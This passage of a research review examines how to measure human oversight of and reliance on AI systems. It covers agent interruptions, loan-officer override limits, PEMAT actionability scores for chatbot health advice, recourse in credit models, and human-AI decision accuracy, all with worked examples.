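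People also control agents by interrupting them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

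That is plausible, but there are more ordinary explanations. People who find the agent unreliable may give up long before their 750th session, so experienced users may differ from new users in more than practice. Experienced users may also set the agent harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. And people who approve each step can correct the agent by refusing a request, which wouldn't count as an interruption. Following the same people over time, and counting refusals and interruptions together, would help test these explanations.

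People also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. A language model sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 per cent, people were supplying missing technical context or correcting something. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People already had enough help in 7 per cent, wanted to take the next step themselves in another 7 per cent, and had changed their minds about the task in 5 per cent. A fall in interruptions could therefore mean better work, faster software or less attention from users.

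Data from Anthropic's own staff are more encouraging. Interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This improvement makes neglect a less likely explanation for the drop, but the data also don't show whether the remaining interventions helped. To test that, a researcher could take a sample of interrupted tasks, let the agent finish copies of them without interruption, and have independent programmers compare the results.

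### Size, timing and feedback

Designers have to decide how much people may change a model's output. The forecasting experiments support a tight limit only when people know no more than the model. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a study of supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments reduced forecasting errors and their small ones were unnecessary. A limit on size would have blocked the adjustments that helped.

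The bank's slider lets the officer change an estimate by at most five points, so it can alter decisions only for people whose estimates are already that close to the bank's cutoff. For everyone else, it gives him only the appearance of control. He can lower the refused applicant's estimate from 27 to 22 per cent, for example, but the bank will still refuse her. If the officer has learned something important that the model doesn't include, he needs to be able to make a large change. The bank could allow this if he writes down what he has learned, and later use these records to check whether such changes were justified.

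Timing also matters, because people who see a prediction before making their own tend to stay near it. In the first maths experiment, people who could use the model freely ended up 8 points from its predictions on average, compared with 19 for people who didn't see them. Staying close helped because the model predicted better than they did, but it would hurt wherever the model was wrong. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments that varied whether people saw an AI system's support before or after they judged criminal defendants, and found that incorrect support affected their judgements. If the bank wants an independent check from its officer, it should record his estimate before showing him the model's.

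With agents, it may help to ask people earlier and less often, because one question about the whole task is easier to take seriously than the fiftieth question about a command. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it shows them, compared with 3 per cent of its permission requests. This doesn't prove that people read plans more carefully, since plans may just need changing more often than commands do.

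Finally, people need to see what their changes did. The slider could show at once whether moving it changes the decision, and a feedback button could show whether it blocks a video, a channel or a topic. Showing people whether their changes were right is harder. Sele and Chugunova gave participants no feedback on accuracy, because in many real uses nobody knows the outcome for a long time. The bank can eventually tell the officer how often the borrowers he approved against the model's advice repaid their loans. It can't tell him how often the applicants he refused would have repaid, so if he is too strict, he could keep making the same mistake for years without noticing.

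## Measuring whether an output tells people what they can do, and whether it would work

A refusal letter helps a loan applicant only if she can find a step in it that she is able to take and that would get her the loan. Researchers usually measure whether she can find a step by having somebody rate the text. Whether she could take the step and whether it would work depend on her circumstances and on the model, and researchers can learn little about either from ratings.

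### Scoring a text for actions

The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT), the checklist that Singh and colleagues drew on, gives health materials separate scores for understandability and actionability. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) commissioned the tool. AHRQ's *What Is the PEMAT?* defines material as actionable when people of diverse backgrounds and levels of health literacy can identify what they can do from it.

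The version for printed text, set out by Shoemaker, Wolf and Brach, in *Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool for Printable Materials (PEMAT-P)* (2013), has 17 items on understandability and seven on actionability. A health professional reads the text as a patient new to the subject would, then gives each item 1 for "agree" or 0 for "disagree". An item earns a point only if the text meets it nearly all the time. Raters can mark some items "not applicable", which takes them out of the sum:

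score = items agreed ÷ (items agreed + items disagreed) × 100.

The bank's directive explanation is "Pay off the $4,000 left on your car loan, then apply again." It names an action, addresses the reader directly and, on a generous reading, breaks the action into steps, so it earns three points. It has no tangible tool, such as a repayment planner, and no picture or diagram to make the step easier, so it gets 0 for both. The two remaining items, on calculations and charts, don't apply, so the score is 3 ÷ 5, or 60 per cent.

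There are so few items that a rater who decides no diagram could help raises the score to 80 per cent. The letter would get 60 per cent whether the applicant had $4,000 in the bank or nothing, and even if it named the wrong loan. AHRQ warns that PEMAT doesn't assess accuracy and that a high score doesn't guarantee that material will work, and recommends testing the material with some patients.

### What the scores show about chatbots

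Researchers now use PEMAT to rate health information written by language models, and they usually find that people could understand the text but would struggle to act on it. *Large Language Models for Generating Patient Education Materials* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 30 studies and found 18 PEMAT evaluations. Most showed good understandability, but weak actionability was widespread. None of the studies used patients as raters. Most studies gave the model a single prompt, and those that reported dates had collected their texts between October 2023 and May 2025, so the models are now old. Another review, *Large language model chatbots for patient education in kidney stones* (Goudrar, Zekraoui and colleagues, 2025), judged both understandability and actionability poor.

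Actionability scores for newer models vary widely. In *Quality and Usability of Prostate Cancer Information Generated by Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (2026), which included ChatGPT 5.2, median scores were 91.7 per cent for understandability and 0 for actionability. But in *Comparative Evaluation of a New Autonomous AI Agent Versus Frontier LLMs* (2026), five systems wrote information sheets on childhood illnesses, and their average actionability scores ranged from 74 to 89 per cent.

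Part of the gap may come from what the researchers asked for. A text scores 0 only if it fails every item, including the one on naming at least one action. A good answer to "What is prostate cancer?" might name no action, whereas a request for an information sheet invites instructions. Differences between the raters may also have contributed. The prostate cancer researchers couldn't calculate how well their two urologists agreed on actionability. They attributed this to the high proportion of items marked "not applicable", an answer the form allows for only two of the seven items.

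Actionability also seems to depend on which model writes the answer. *Evaluating large language models using the Type 2 Diabetes Health Education guideline* compared four models and measured how consistently the scores ranked them, on a scale where 1 means the same order every time. Consistency was 0.95 for actionability but only 0.43 for understandability. The models' differences in actionability probably have a lot to do with their standard styles of answer, which a prompt could change.

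Some studies also apply a pass mark. *Evaluating GPT-4 Responses on Scars or Keloids for Patient Education* counted 70 per cent as a pass and attributed this to PEMAT's guidelines, but the form by Shoemaker and colleagues contains no such threshold. The same study cut the actionability items to three because the answers were plain text. An answer rated on all three can score only 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent, so it needed full marks to pass. Reporting the difference between the same raters' scores for two versions of a text is safer than using a pass mark.

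Patients can also ask a chatbot follow-up questions, such as "What should I do first?" when an answer is vague, so researchers who want to score a chatbot fairly should let people ask them. *Patient Facing AI Chatbots in Digital Orthodontic Education* uses PEMAT to score written answers without any follow-up, and treats the results as experts' opinions on clarity and practicality, not as a test of the chatbot's counselling.

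### Asking the people who would have to act

PEMAT relies on professionals who imagine being the reader, whereas Singh and colleagues built their questionnaire for readers to answer themselves. They started with 22 questions from instruments used in health education, management research, shared medical decisions and security advice, and cut them to seven. The first column of the table below paraphrases the seven questions.

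In one study, people saw two explanations of the same case and picked the more "actionable" one. The researchers left the word undefined because their own definition would have favoured their questionnaire. In the other study, different people rated one explanation at a time on the seven questions. The two studies had 165 participants in all, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some imagined being a loan applicant, and others imagined supervising an employee who a model predicted would resign. The explanations were prototypes, counterfactuals and directives.

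In the forced choices, people in both settings picked directive explanations most often, then counterfactuals, then prototypes, and all the differences were statistically significant. The ratings were much less clear-cut. The table shows where directive explanations were rated significantly higher.

| The information… | Above counterfactual: loans | Above counterfactual: staff | Above prototype: loans | Above prototype: staff |
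|---|---|---|---|---|
| is clear | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| helps me see the reasons for the decision | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| is relevant to my situation | No | No | Yes | No |
| is socially appropriate | No | No | Yes | No |
| lets me find and correct mistakes about me | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| lets me identify a feasible action | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| lets me break an action into steps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

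Breaking an action into steps is the only measure on which directive explanations beat counterfactuals in both settings. Their lead on reasons in the loan case is doubtful because the reported statistics are inconsistent. Three differences as clear as those in the paper would need an overall test statistic more than twice the published one. Singh and colleagues suggest that clarity helps explain why people preferred directives to counterfactuals, but their ratings show no detectable difference in clarity.

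Surprisingly, directives had no detectable advantage on identifying a feasible action, which is their purpose. One participant remarked that counterfactuals might not give specific actions, but that the average person would know how to improve a credit score. Even if that is true of credit scores, it may not be true of less familiar decisions. With only about 40 raters in each setting, the study could also have missed a moderate difference.

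The supervisors rated no kind of explanation significantly more relevant or socially appropriate than another, presumably because any advice was for the employee to follow. Because a person's role affects their ratings, a bank shouldn't ask its loan officers to fill in this questionnaire on behalf of applicants.

All of these ratings measure only perceived actionability, because people can agree that repaying $4,000 is feasible without having to find the money. The questionnaire is useful for comparing drafts of a letter, especially if the researcher analyses each question separately, as Singh and colleagues do. Otherwise, a high score for politeness could hide a low one for feasible actions. Singh and colleagues leave it to later work to find out whether high ratings go with effective action.

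### From a catalogue of actions to a prediction

Designers also need to know which actions the loan officer wants to take, and the catalogue by Mansi and colleagues can help. They showed 14 doctors and teachers a realistic but non-working screen and had them talk through what they would do with it, for 72 minutes on average. The catalogue lists 13 interactions with the system, 17 actions outside it and 30 mental actions. Mansi and Riedl had earlier found only seven interactions with the system and six actions outside it in the research literature, so professionals seem to want to do far more with explanations than researchers expect.

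The 12 kinds of information cover how the model works, how it was made, the setting people use it in, and who is responsible. Participants most often wanted links to sources they already trusted, such as medical guidelines or state averages for a school test. Information about how to get help led to the most actions outside the system, and people wanted to know how long the help would take. One doctor thought a medical question needed an answer within 20 minutes, and a teacher would lose faith in a system that took a semester to correct an error.

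The catalogue lists actions people said they would take. The researchers counted 2,190 mentions of mental actions and 470 of all other actions combined, but the counts depend on how finely coders divide up what people say, and a sample of 14 people is too small to show how common any action is. The catalogue is best used as a source of hypotheses.

Mansi and colleagues use the term "user variables" for information about a person's own data and how those data connect to the output. One of the most common outside actions linked to this information is consulting another person about a decision. For the bank, that entry might become this prediction: "Compared with officers who see only the estimate, officers who also see which of an applicant's details produced it will consult a colleague about more of the applications that contain an error, but no more of those without errors."

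The bank could test this with 20 old applications. In five of them, it would list a loan as open even though the applicant's papers show she has repaid it. If officers who see the explanation consult a colleague about three of those five, and officers who don't see it do so for only one, the result supports the prediction. If the officers who see the explanation also consult more often about the other 15, it may only have made them nervous. If they telephone the applicant instead of consulting a colleague, the designers predicted the wrong action and should revise either the prediction or the screen.

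Mansi and colleagues sketch a similar revision for a system that helps welfare workers identify children at risk. Its designers might expect a risk score to change which cases workers investigate, then discover that workers mainly want to discuss cases with someone. The example illustrates the method, but they haven't tested whether designers who use the catalogue build better systems.

### Whether any action is possible

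Neither catalogues nor ratings measure whether the applicant can do what the letter suggests. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019), Ustun, Spangher and Liu measure how many people could change a model's decision by changing inputs they can act on, and how hard those changes would be.

This requires sorting the model's inputs. Some are fixed, such as age at the time of application or a late payment last year. Others can change in only one direction or at a limited speed: nobody can gain two years' experience in a job by June. Open loans come in whole numbers and can't fall below zero. Once the researcher has written these limits down, the search for the best advice becomes

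minimise cost(a), subject to score(x + a) ≥ cutoff and a ∈ A(x),

where x stands for the person's current details, a for a set of changes to them and A(x) for all the changes that this person could make. Many counterfactual searches leave out the last condition, which is how they arrive at advice to be ten years older.

Suppose a small lender approves anyone for whom

0.4 × income + 0.6 × years in job − 0.5 × open loans ≥ 3,

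with income in tens of thousands of dollars. Daniel earns $50,000, has been in his job for two years and has three open loans. He scores 2.0 + 1.2 − 1.5 = 1.7, so he is 1.3 short. He owes $900 on one loan, $1,600 on another and $11,000 on the third.

| Plan | New score | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Repay all three loans | 3.2 | $13,500 |
| Stay in the job about 2.2 years longer | 3.0 | Time |
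| Earn $32,500 more in the same job | 3.0 | A 65 per cent pay rise |
| Repay the two smaller loans and wait six months | 3.0 | $2,500 and some time |

Repaying two loans without waiting would leave him at 2.7. If he changes only one input, he has to clear all three.

Which of these changes is smallest depends on the units. In the rule's own units, the single changes are 3 loans, 2.2 years and 3.25 units of $10,000, so waiting is the smallest. If the lender recorded time in months, waiting would count as about 26 and repaying the loans would be the smallest, even though Daniel's situation would be the same.

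Researchers can correct for differences in units. Singh and colleagues used software that divides each change by how much that input typically varies between people. Ustun and colleagues can measure a change by how far it would move somebody up or down the ranking of all applicants. Both are sensible defaults, but they measure what is unusual in the data, and that is only loosely related to what is difficult for Daniel. If he needs the money this spring, a plan that takes two years is useless to him, however small it looks. For many people in his position, the easiest plan would be the last one in the table, which changes two inputs, so a search that favours changes to a single input would never find it.

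The best way to learn what is hard for people is to ask them. A study could ask participants how much they could spend and how long they could wait, then report how many dollars and months each recommendation would take. It could also show them several plans and record which they choose.

### People with no way to change the decision

Ruth is retired, with a pension of $20,000, no job and no loans, so she scores 0.8. To change that score, her pension would have to rise to $75,000, because she has no debts to repay and no job to stay in. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues call such an outcome a fixed prediction in *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023). They found that models trained on consumer-finance data can produce fixed predictions without anyone intending it.

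For this lender's rule, researchers can check for recourse simply by calculating each applicant's score with the best values he or she could reach within a year. If Daniel could get a rise of at most $5,000, stay another year and clear his loans, he would reach 2.2 + 1.8 − 0 = 4.0, so he has recourse. Ruth's best score is still well below 3, so she doesn't. In a more complicated model, a change that looks like an improvement may lower the score, so researchers may have to check every combination a person could reach. A quick search that finds no counterfactual doesn't prove that none exists.

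Before testing explanations on refused applicants, a researcher should report what share of them have a feasible action. If 50 out of 200 have none, a perfect letter can lead at most 150 to approval. The other 50 need a letter that says plainly that nothing they can do within the year would change the result. They can then go to another lender or challenge the rule instead of spending money on another application that would be refused. Such a letter would score badly on a questionnaire that rewards listing steps, but it would be more useful to Ruth than five clear, courteous steps that couldn't work.

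### Reasons that people can't use

Lenders often explain a refusal by listing the inputs that counted most against the applicant. Suppose the average applicant earns $60,000, has been in the same job for five years and has two open loans, which gives a score of 4.4. Daniel scores 2.7 points lower. His short time in the job accounts for 1.8 of that, his extra loan for 0.5 and his lower income for 0.4.

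His letter would therefore give "short time in current job" as the main reason, but another year there would add only 0.6. Repaying his loans is the only single change that could get him approved within a year, yet his loans are second on the list, far behind time in job. The list understates the effect of repaying them because it compares him with the average applicant, who also has loans, whereas he could repay all of his.

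Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues found in *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) that this practice can give borrowers reasons they can't use to get a better result. They propose ranking inputs by how likely changing each one is to get a person the desired decision. If Daniel can get a rise of at most $5,000 within a year, no change he could make to his income or his time in the job is enough by itself, so both score 0. He could repay one, two or three loans, and only repaying three would work, so loans score 1/3 and rank first. But scores for single inputs can miss combinations that would work, such as repaying two loans and waiting six months.

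A fixed input can still be worth mentioning, because the lender may have recorded it wrongly. If Daniel had actually been in his job for six years, his score should have been 2.0 + 3.6 − 1.5 = 4.1, and the most useful fact in the letter would be that the lender had counted only two years. A good letter might separate what he should check from what he could change. A study could test each part separately, by planting an error in some applications and counting how many people report it.

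### When one change causes another

The table's figures hold only if Daniel can change one input without changing the others. Most people who get a 65 per cent pay rise get it by changing jobs. If Daniel did that, his time in the job would reset to zero and his score would be 0.4 × 8.25 + 0 − 1.5 = 1.8, almost exactly where he started. To be approved straight after changing jobs, he would have to earn $112,500.

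He can also benefit when inputs change together. If his pay rises by about $1,500 a year while he stays, he gains roughly 0.66 points a year instead of 0.6 and waits two years instead of 2.2. Working overtime might raise his income and help him pay off his loans sooner.

Correlations in the lender's data won't reliably reveal these effects. People with high incomes may tend to have been in their jobs for a long time, so software that keeps recommendations close to typical applicants might pair a higher income with more years in a job. For Daniel, a higher income would probably come with fewer years in his job. The software needs a model of what causes what. Singh and colleagues note that researchers have proposed ways to recommend actions when such a model is available, but usually nobody has a complete one. A practical check is to ask people who know the subject, such as debt advisers, what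 else would change if somebody followed the recommendations.

Some actions change the score without changing what it is meant to predict. Daniel could combine his three loans into one. He would owe just as much, but his score would rise to 2.7, and six more months in his job would then get him approved. The advice would have worked for Daniel, but the lender might disagree, because a borrower with one loan of $13,500 may be no more likely to repay than one with three loans totaling the same amount. A study should therefore record approval and later repayment separately.

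### When the model changes first

Lenders can update their models while an applicant is still following their advice. Suppose Daniel repays his two smaller loans and waits six months, which brings him to exactly 3.0, but the lender has meanwhile raised its cutoff to 3.2. He is refused again despite doing everything in the letter. Repaying the third loan as well would have brought him to 3.5, but it would have cost another $11,000. The cheapest plan usually only just reaches the cutoff, so it is the most likely to fail if the lender's model changes.

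The advice itself may cause the change. If thousands of applicants follow a letter's advice to combine their loans, the number of open loans will no longer distinguish careful borrowers from risky ones. The next model will probably give that number less weight, so people who follow the old advice later will gain less.

A lender can measure this problem without recruiting participants by taking the recommendations it sent out a year ago, assuming that every applicant followed them exactly, and running the results through the current model. If 500 people received advice and the current model would approve 400 of them, 80 per cent of the advice still works. The lender can then recommend larger changes, put an expiry date on its letters or promise to honour them for a year. A promise protects the applicant best, because she doesn't have to make extra changes as a safety margin.

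### Following people afterwards

All of these checks assume that people carry out the advice. To find out whether they do, researchers have to follow real applicants for months. Few studies have done this, and none of the rating studies or interviews described above did.

The bank is well placed to run a randomised trial. It could randomly assign refused applicants to receive a letter with either a counterfactual or a directive explanation, provided both letters met its legal duties, and count how many in each group it approved within a year. If 10 per cent of people who get the first letter succeed and the bank wants to detect a rise to 15 per cent with the second, the usual sample-size formula gives about 680 people per group. A large lender could manage that number more easily than a laboratory could.

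The analysis has to include everyone who received a letter. Suppose the bank sends directive letters to 1,000 people, 100 of them later apply again, and it approves 80. Only 8 per cent of the people it advised got a loan, but the bank could advertise a success rate of 80 per cent by counting only those who reapplied. If 50 out of 1,000 people who received the other letter also get a loan, the directive letter has raised the success rate by three percentage points.

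Recording where people drop out also helps. Some won't read the letter. Others will understand the step but lack the money, give up halfway, or finish it and never apply again. These problems need different remedies, and only the first needs a clearer letter. The researcher should also contact people who don't return, since some will have borrowed elsewhere, and ask what they spent or gave up to follow the advice. A count of approvals won't show that an applicant who emptied her savings to repay her car loan and was then refused again is worse off than one who ignored the letter.

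A quicker test, which takes an afternoon, can fill part of the gap. The researcher asks people who have recently been refused a loan to read a letter and write down what they would do next, how much they could spend and how long it would take. She then runs each plan through the model, including likely side effects such as the years of job tenure lost by changing jobs. The share of people whose own plan is affordable and would change the decision is a demonstrated measure of actionability. The test would expose a letter that people rate highly but can't use, though it can't show who would carry out their plan.

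## Measuring the decisions people make with AI advice

The refused applicant may need a year to act on her letter, but the loan officer acts on the model's advice within minutes. The bank can test him on old loans to find out whether he followed the advice and whether it improved his decisions.

### Deciding twice

In the usual procedure, the officer reads a file, records an answer, sees the system's answer, and then keeps or changes his own. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. Without the first answer, a researcher can't tell an officer who took the system's advice from one who would have given the same answer anyway.

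Suppose he works through 100 files, answering "repaid" or "defaulted" for each. He would get 70 right on his own, and the system gets 80 right. They disagree on 30 files. He switches to the system's answer in 12 of the 20 where the system is right and in 4 of the 10 where it is wrong.

| Who was right at first | Files | Officer's final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 |
| Only the system | 20 | 12 |
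| Only the officer | 10 | 6 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 |

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures for results like these. Correct switching, which they call "relative AI reliance", is how often a person whose first answer was wrong switches to correct advice, here 12 ÷ 20 = 60 per cent. Correct resistance, which they call "relative self-reliance", is how often a person whose first answer was right keeps it despite wrong advice, here 6 ÷ 10 = 60 per cent. Both measures leave out the 70 files on which the officer and the system agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whose judgement he followed.

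A researcher has to report both rates, since either is easy to raise by lowering the other. Someone who always switches to the system's answer has 100 per cent correct switching and no resistance. Someone who tosses a coin whenever he disagrees with the system will get about 50 per cent on each. The two rates add up to about 100 per cent for anybody who can't tell good advice from bad, however often he switches. The officer's rates add up to 120 per cent, so he has some ability to tell them apart. His final accuracy is 78 per cent, which is better than the 70 per cent he gets without advice but still below the system's 80 per cent.

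### Why agreement isn't success

Many studies report how often people's final answers agree with the system, or how often they change their minds after seeing its advice. Three officers could have identical scores on both measures and make very different decisions. Each of these three switches 16 times:

| Officer | Switches to right advice (of 20) | Switches to wrong advice (of 10) | Agreement with the system | Final accuracy |
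|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 0 | 86% | 86% |
| B | 12 | 4 | 86% | 78% |
| C | 6 | 10 | 86% | 66% |

Officer B is the one in the example. Officer A beats the system, and officer C would have done better without it. Agreement is especially misleading when the system is more accurate than its users, because anything that makes them follow it more, including a confident tone, will then tend to raise their accuracy too. The researcher may conclude that users have learned to judge the advice when they are only following it more often.

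It is also misleading to count every wrong answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis found that nearly half of the studies they reviewed did this. Suppose the system is wrong on 20 files and officer B ends up wrong on 14 of them, an apparent over-reliance rate of 70 per cent. If he had already made the same mistake on ten of those 14 before seeing any advice, he switched from a right answer to a wrong one on only four of the ten files he had first judged correctly.

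Self-reports of how much people rely on a system can't replace observations of how they use it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed the system's advice, and accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation. People who reported relying on the system more also tended to use the underlying evidence less.

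### What the two rates reveal in a real experiment

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone answered, saw a model's verdict and answered again. Half of them also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the verdict.

| Result | Verdict only | Verdict with highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct switching | 29.6% | 38.9% |
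| Correct resistance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The first group mostly kept their own answers and barely distinguished right advice from wrong, switching in 29.6 per cent of cases when the advice was right and 28.1 per cent when it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues interpret this group's high resistance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but such similar rates don't support that. With highlights, people switched to right advice 38.9 per cent of the time and to wrong advice 30.6 per cent, which suggests they could distinguish the two slightly better.

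Even this improvement is uncertain. The rise in correct switching was at the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05), and the margin of error on correct resistance includes a possible fall of about ten points. The groups differed significantly in how much their accuracy changed from first to final answers (p = 0.02), but not in their final accuracy.

The researchers had chosen the reviews so that the model was wrong on half of them, although it was 86 per cent accurate on the full set. A study of whether people resist wrong advice needs many examples of it. If a bank tested its officers on 20 ordinary files and the system was right on 18, each officer would have at most two chances to resist. Adding errors, however, means that final accuracy no longer represents normal use. The bank can correct for this by applying the measured rates to its usual mix of files, but this assumes that officers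 would treat a system that is usually right in the same way. They may well not, especially if they learn how often it errs.

### Advice that comes as a number

For numerical advice, researchers measure how far people move towards it. The weight on advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Suppose the officer values a house at $300,000, sees that a model values it at $350,000 and settles on $330,000. His weight on the advice is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6. A weight of 0 means he ignored the model, and 1 means he adopted its figure.

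The measure is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If he had started at $349,000 and ended at $345,000, his weight would be −4, and one such answer can distort a group's average. If his first estimate had equaled the advice, the weight would be undefined. Researchers should decide how to handle these cases before they see the data.

Like agreement, the weight doesn't show whether following the advice was wise. The best weight depends on how accurate the person and the model are. If neither is biased and their errors are unrelated, it is

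(person's typical error)² ÷ [(person's typical error)² + (model's typical error)²].

With typical errors of $40,000 for the officer and $20,000 for the model, the best weight for the model's valuation is 1,600 ÷ 2,000 = 0.8. The combined valuation would have a typical error of about $18,000, slightly less than the model's. Someone much less accurate than a model can still improve on it a little, if he makes different mistakes and doesn't give his own opinion too much weight.

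### What happens on average

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, show how well people usually perform with AI advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which tested people alone, the AI system alone and the two together. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people classified things with or without an AI system and its explanations.

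Both report standardised differences, meaning the gap between two averages divided by how much individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| *Vaccaro and colleagues* | | |
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
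| The same, for decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| *Haag* | | |
| AI with explanations against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI without them | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

As with the loan officer, people typically make better decisions with AI advice than without it, but they would have done better still by leaving the task to whichever of the two was more accurate. This comparison is slightly unfair to people using AI advice, because researchers pick the more accurate of the two after seeing the scores, and the higher of two uncertain scores tends to overstate accuracy. Results also vary greatly between experiments, so the averages poorly predict how people will do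 with any particular system.

People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when people were worse. One study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe found both patterns with the same interface and the same kind of participants. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55 per cent accurate, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the figures were 81, 73 and 90 per cent.

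Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That may be true, but stubbornness alone would produce the same pattern. If people switch to right advice 40 per cent of the time and to wrong advice 10 per cent of the time, whatever the task, they would get 60 + 8 + 9 = 77 files right in the loan example, three fewer than the system alone. If the abilities were swapped, so that only the person was right on 20 files and only the system on ten, the same habits would give 60 + 18 + 4 = 82, two more than the person alone. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by reporting correct switching and correct resistance, but not by reporting accuracy alone.

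Explanations added very little. If individual accuracy varies by about 12 percentage points, Haag's 0.09 is a gain of roughly one point. Even that may be too high, because the difference was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the 17 studies with a low risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in the four with a high risk. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected how well people and AI performed together.

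Haag also found no significant difference between kinds of explanation. The estimates were 0.11 for feature importance and similar displays, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, with wide margins of error for the last two. Some explanations may still help, because the meta-analysis covers only accuracy on classification tasks and leaves out studies that gave explanations afterwards to help people learn. A study would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.09, so most experiments on explanations have been far too small to detect an effect of that size.

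### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

People who consult a chatbot have to describe the problem and judge the answer, and either step can go wrong. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied this with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined being the patient and chose one of five courses of action, ranging from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They also listed the medical conditions they had considered.

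Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, which for most people meant an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers compared the actions participants chose with the three doctors' unanimous answers, and the medical conditions they named with lists written by four other doctors.

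Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases on average and chose the right action in 56 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 35 per cent of cases and chose the right action in at most about 44 per cent. The control group did just as well at choosing an action, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using the models.

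The conversations show where the information went missing.

| Stage | At least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model given the whole scenario | 91–99% |
| Model talking to a participant | 66–73% |
| Participant's final answer | Less than 35% |

The first loss occurred because people left out details. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

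The second loss was larger. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were relevant. People listed an average of 1.3, of which 39 per cent were relevant, so they were hardly better than chance at choosing among the suggestions. But part of this loss comes from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it contained one relevant condition, however many irrelevant ones it also contained, so a participant who copied everything the chatbot had mentioned would have scored about 69 per cent. The results for courses of action don't have this problem, because people could choose only one. The gap between the models and their users was much smaller for those results.

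These models date from 2024, and current ones may ask better questions and give clearer advice. Participants were also playing a part, without the fear or physical sensations of a real illness. The finding more likely to last is that tests without people failed to predict the results. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. When other language models played the patients, they named a relevant condition in 61 per cent of conversations, and their scores on a scenario did not predict how real people would do on it.

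Medical training doesn't remove the problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and another in which doctors made diagnoses only slightly better with a language model. In both, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it. Overall accuracy can't show whether these doctors rejected too much good advice or accepted too much bad advice. To find out, a hospital has to record doctors' answers before they see the advice and include cases in which the advice is wrong. It also has to give half of the doctors an explanation with the faulty advice, because a persuasive explanation may make an error harder to reject.

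One alternative is to combine the opinions of people and machines without showing either the other's answer. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. The combined diagnoses were more accurate than those of doctors or AI systems alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes, which partly offset each other. Combining opinions this way removes the risk that advice will sway the doctor, but it also means that no single person has weighed all the evidence and can answer for the decision.

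### What each design choice costs

Asking people for a first answer before they see the advice is itself an intervention, because it makes them think about the case. In the apartment experiments, this seemed to undo the harm of showing them the model's formula. But people who have committed to an answer may also defend it. Researchers call designs that make people think before they accept advice "cognitive forcing", and Raees and Papangelis list it among the interventions with positive results. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) warns that it can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

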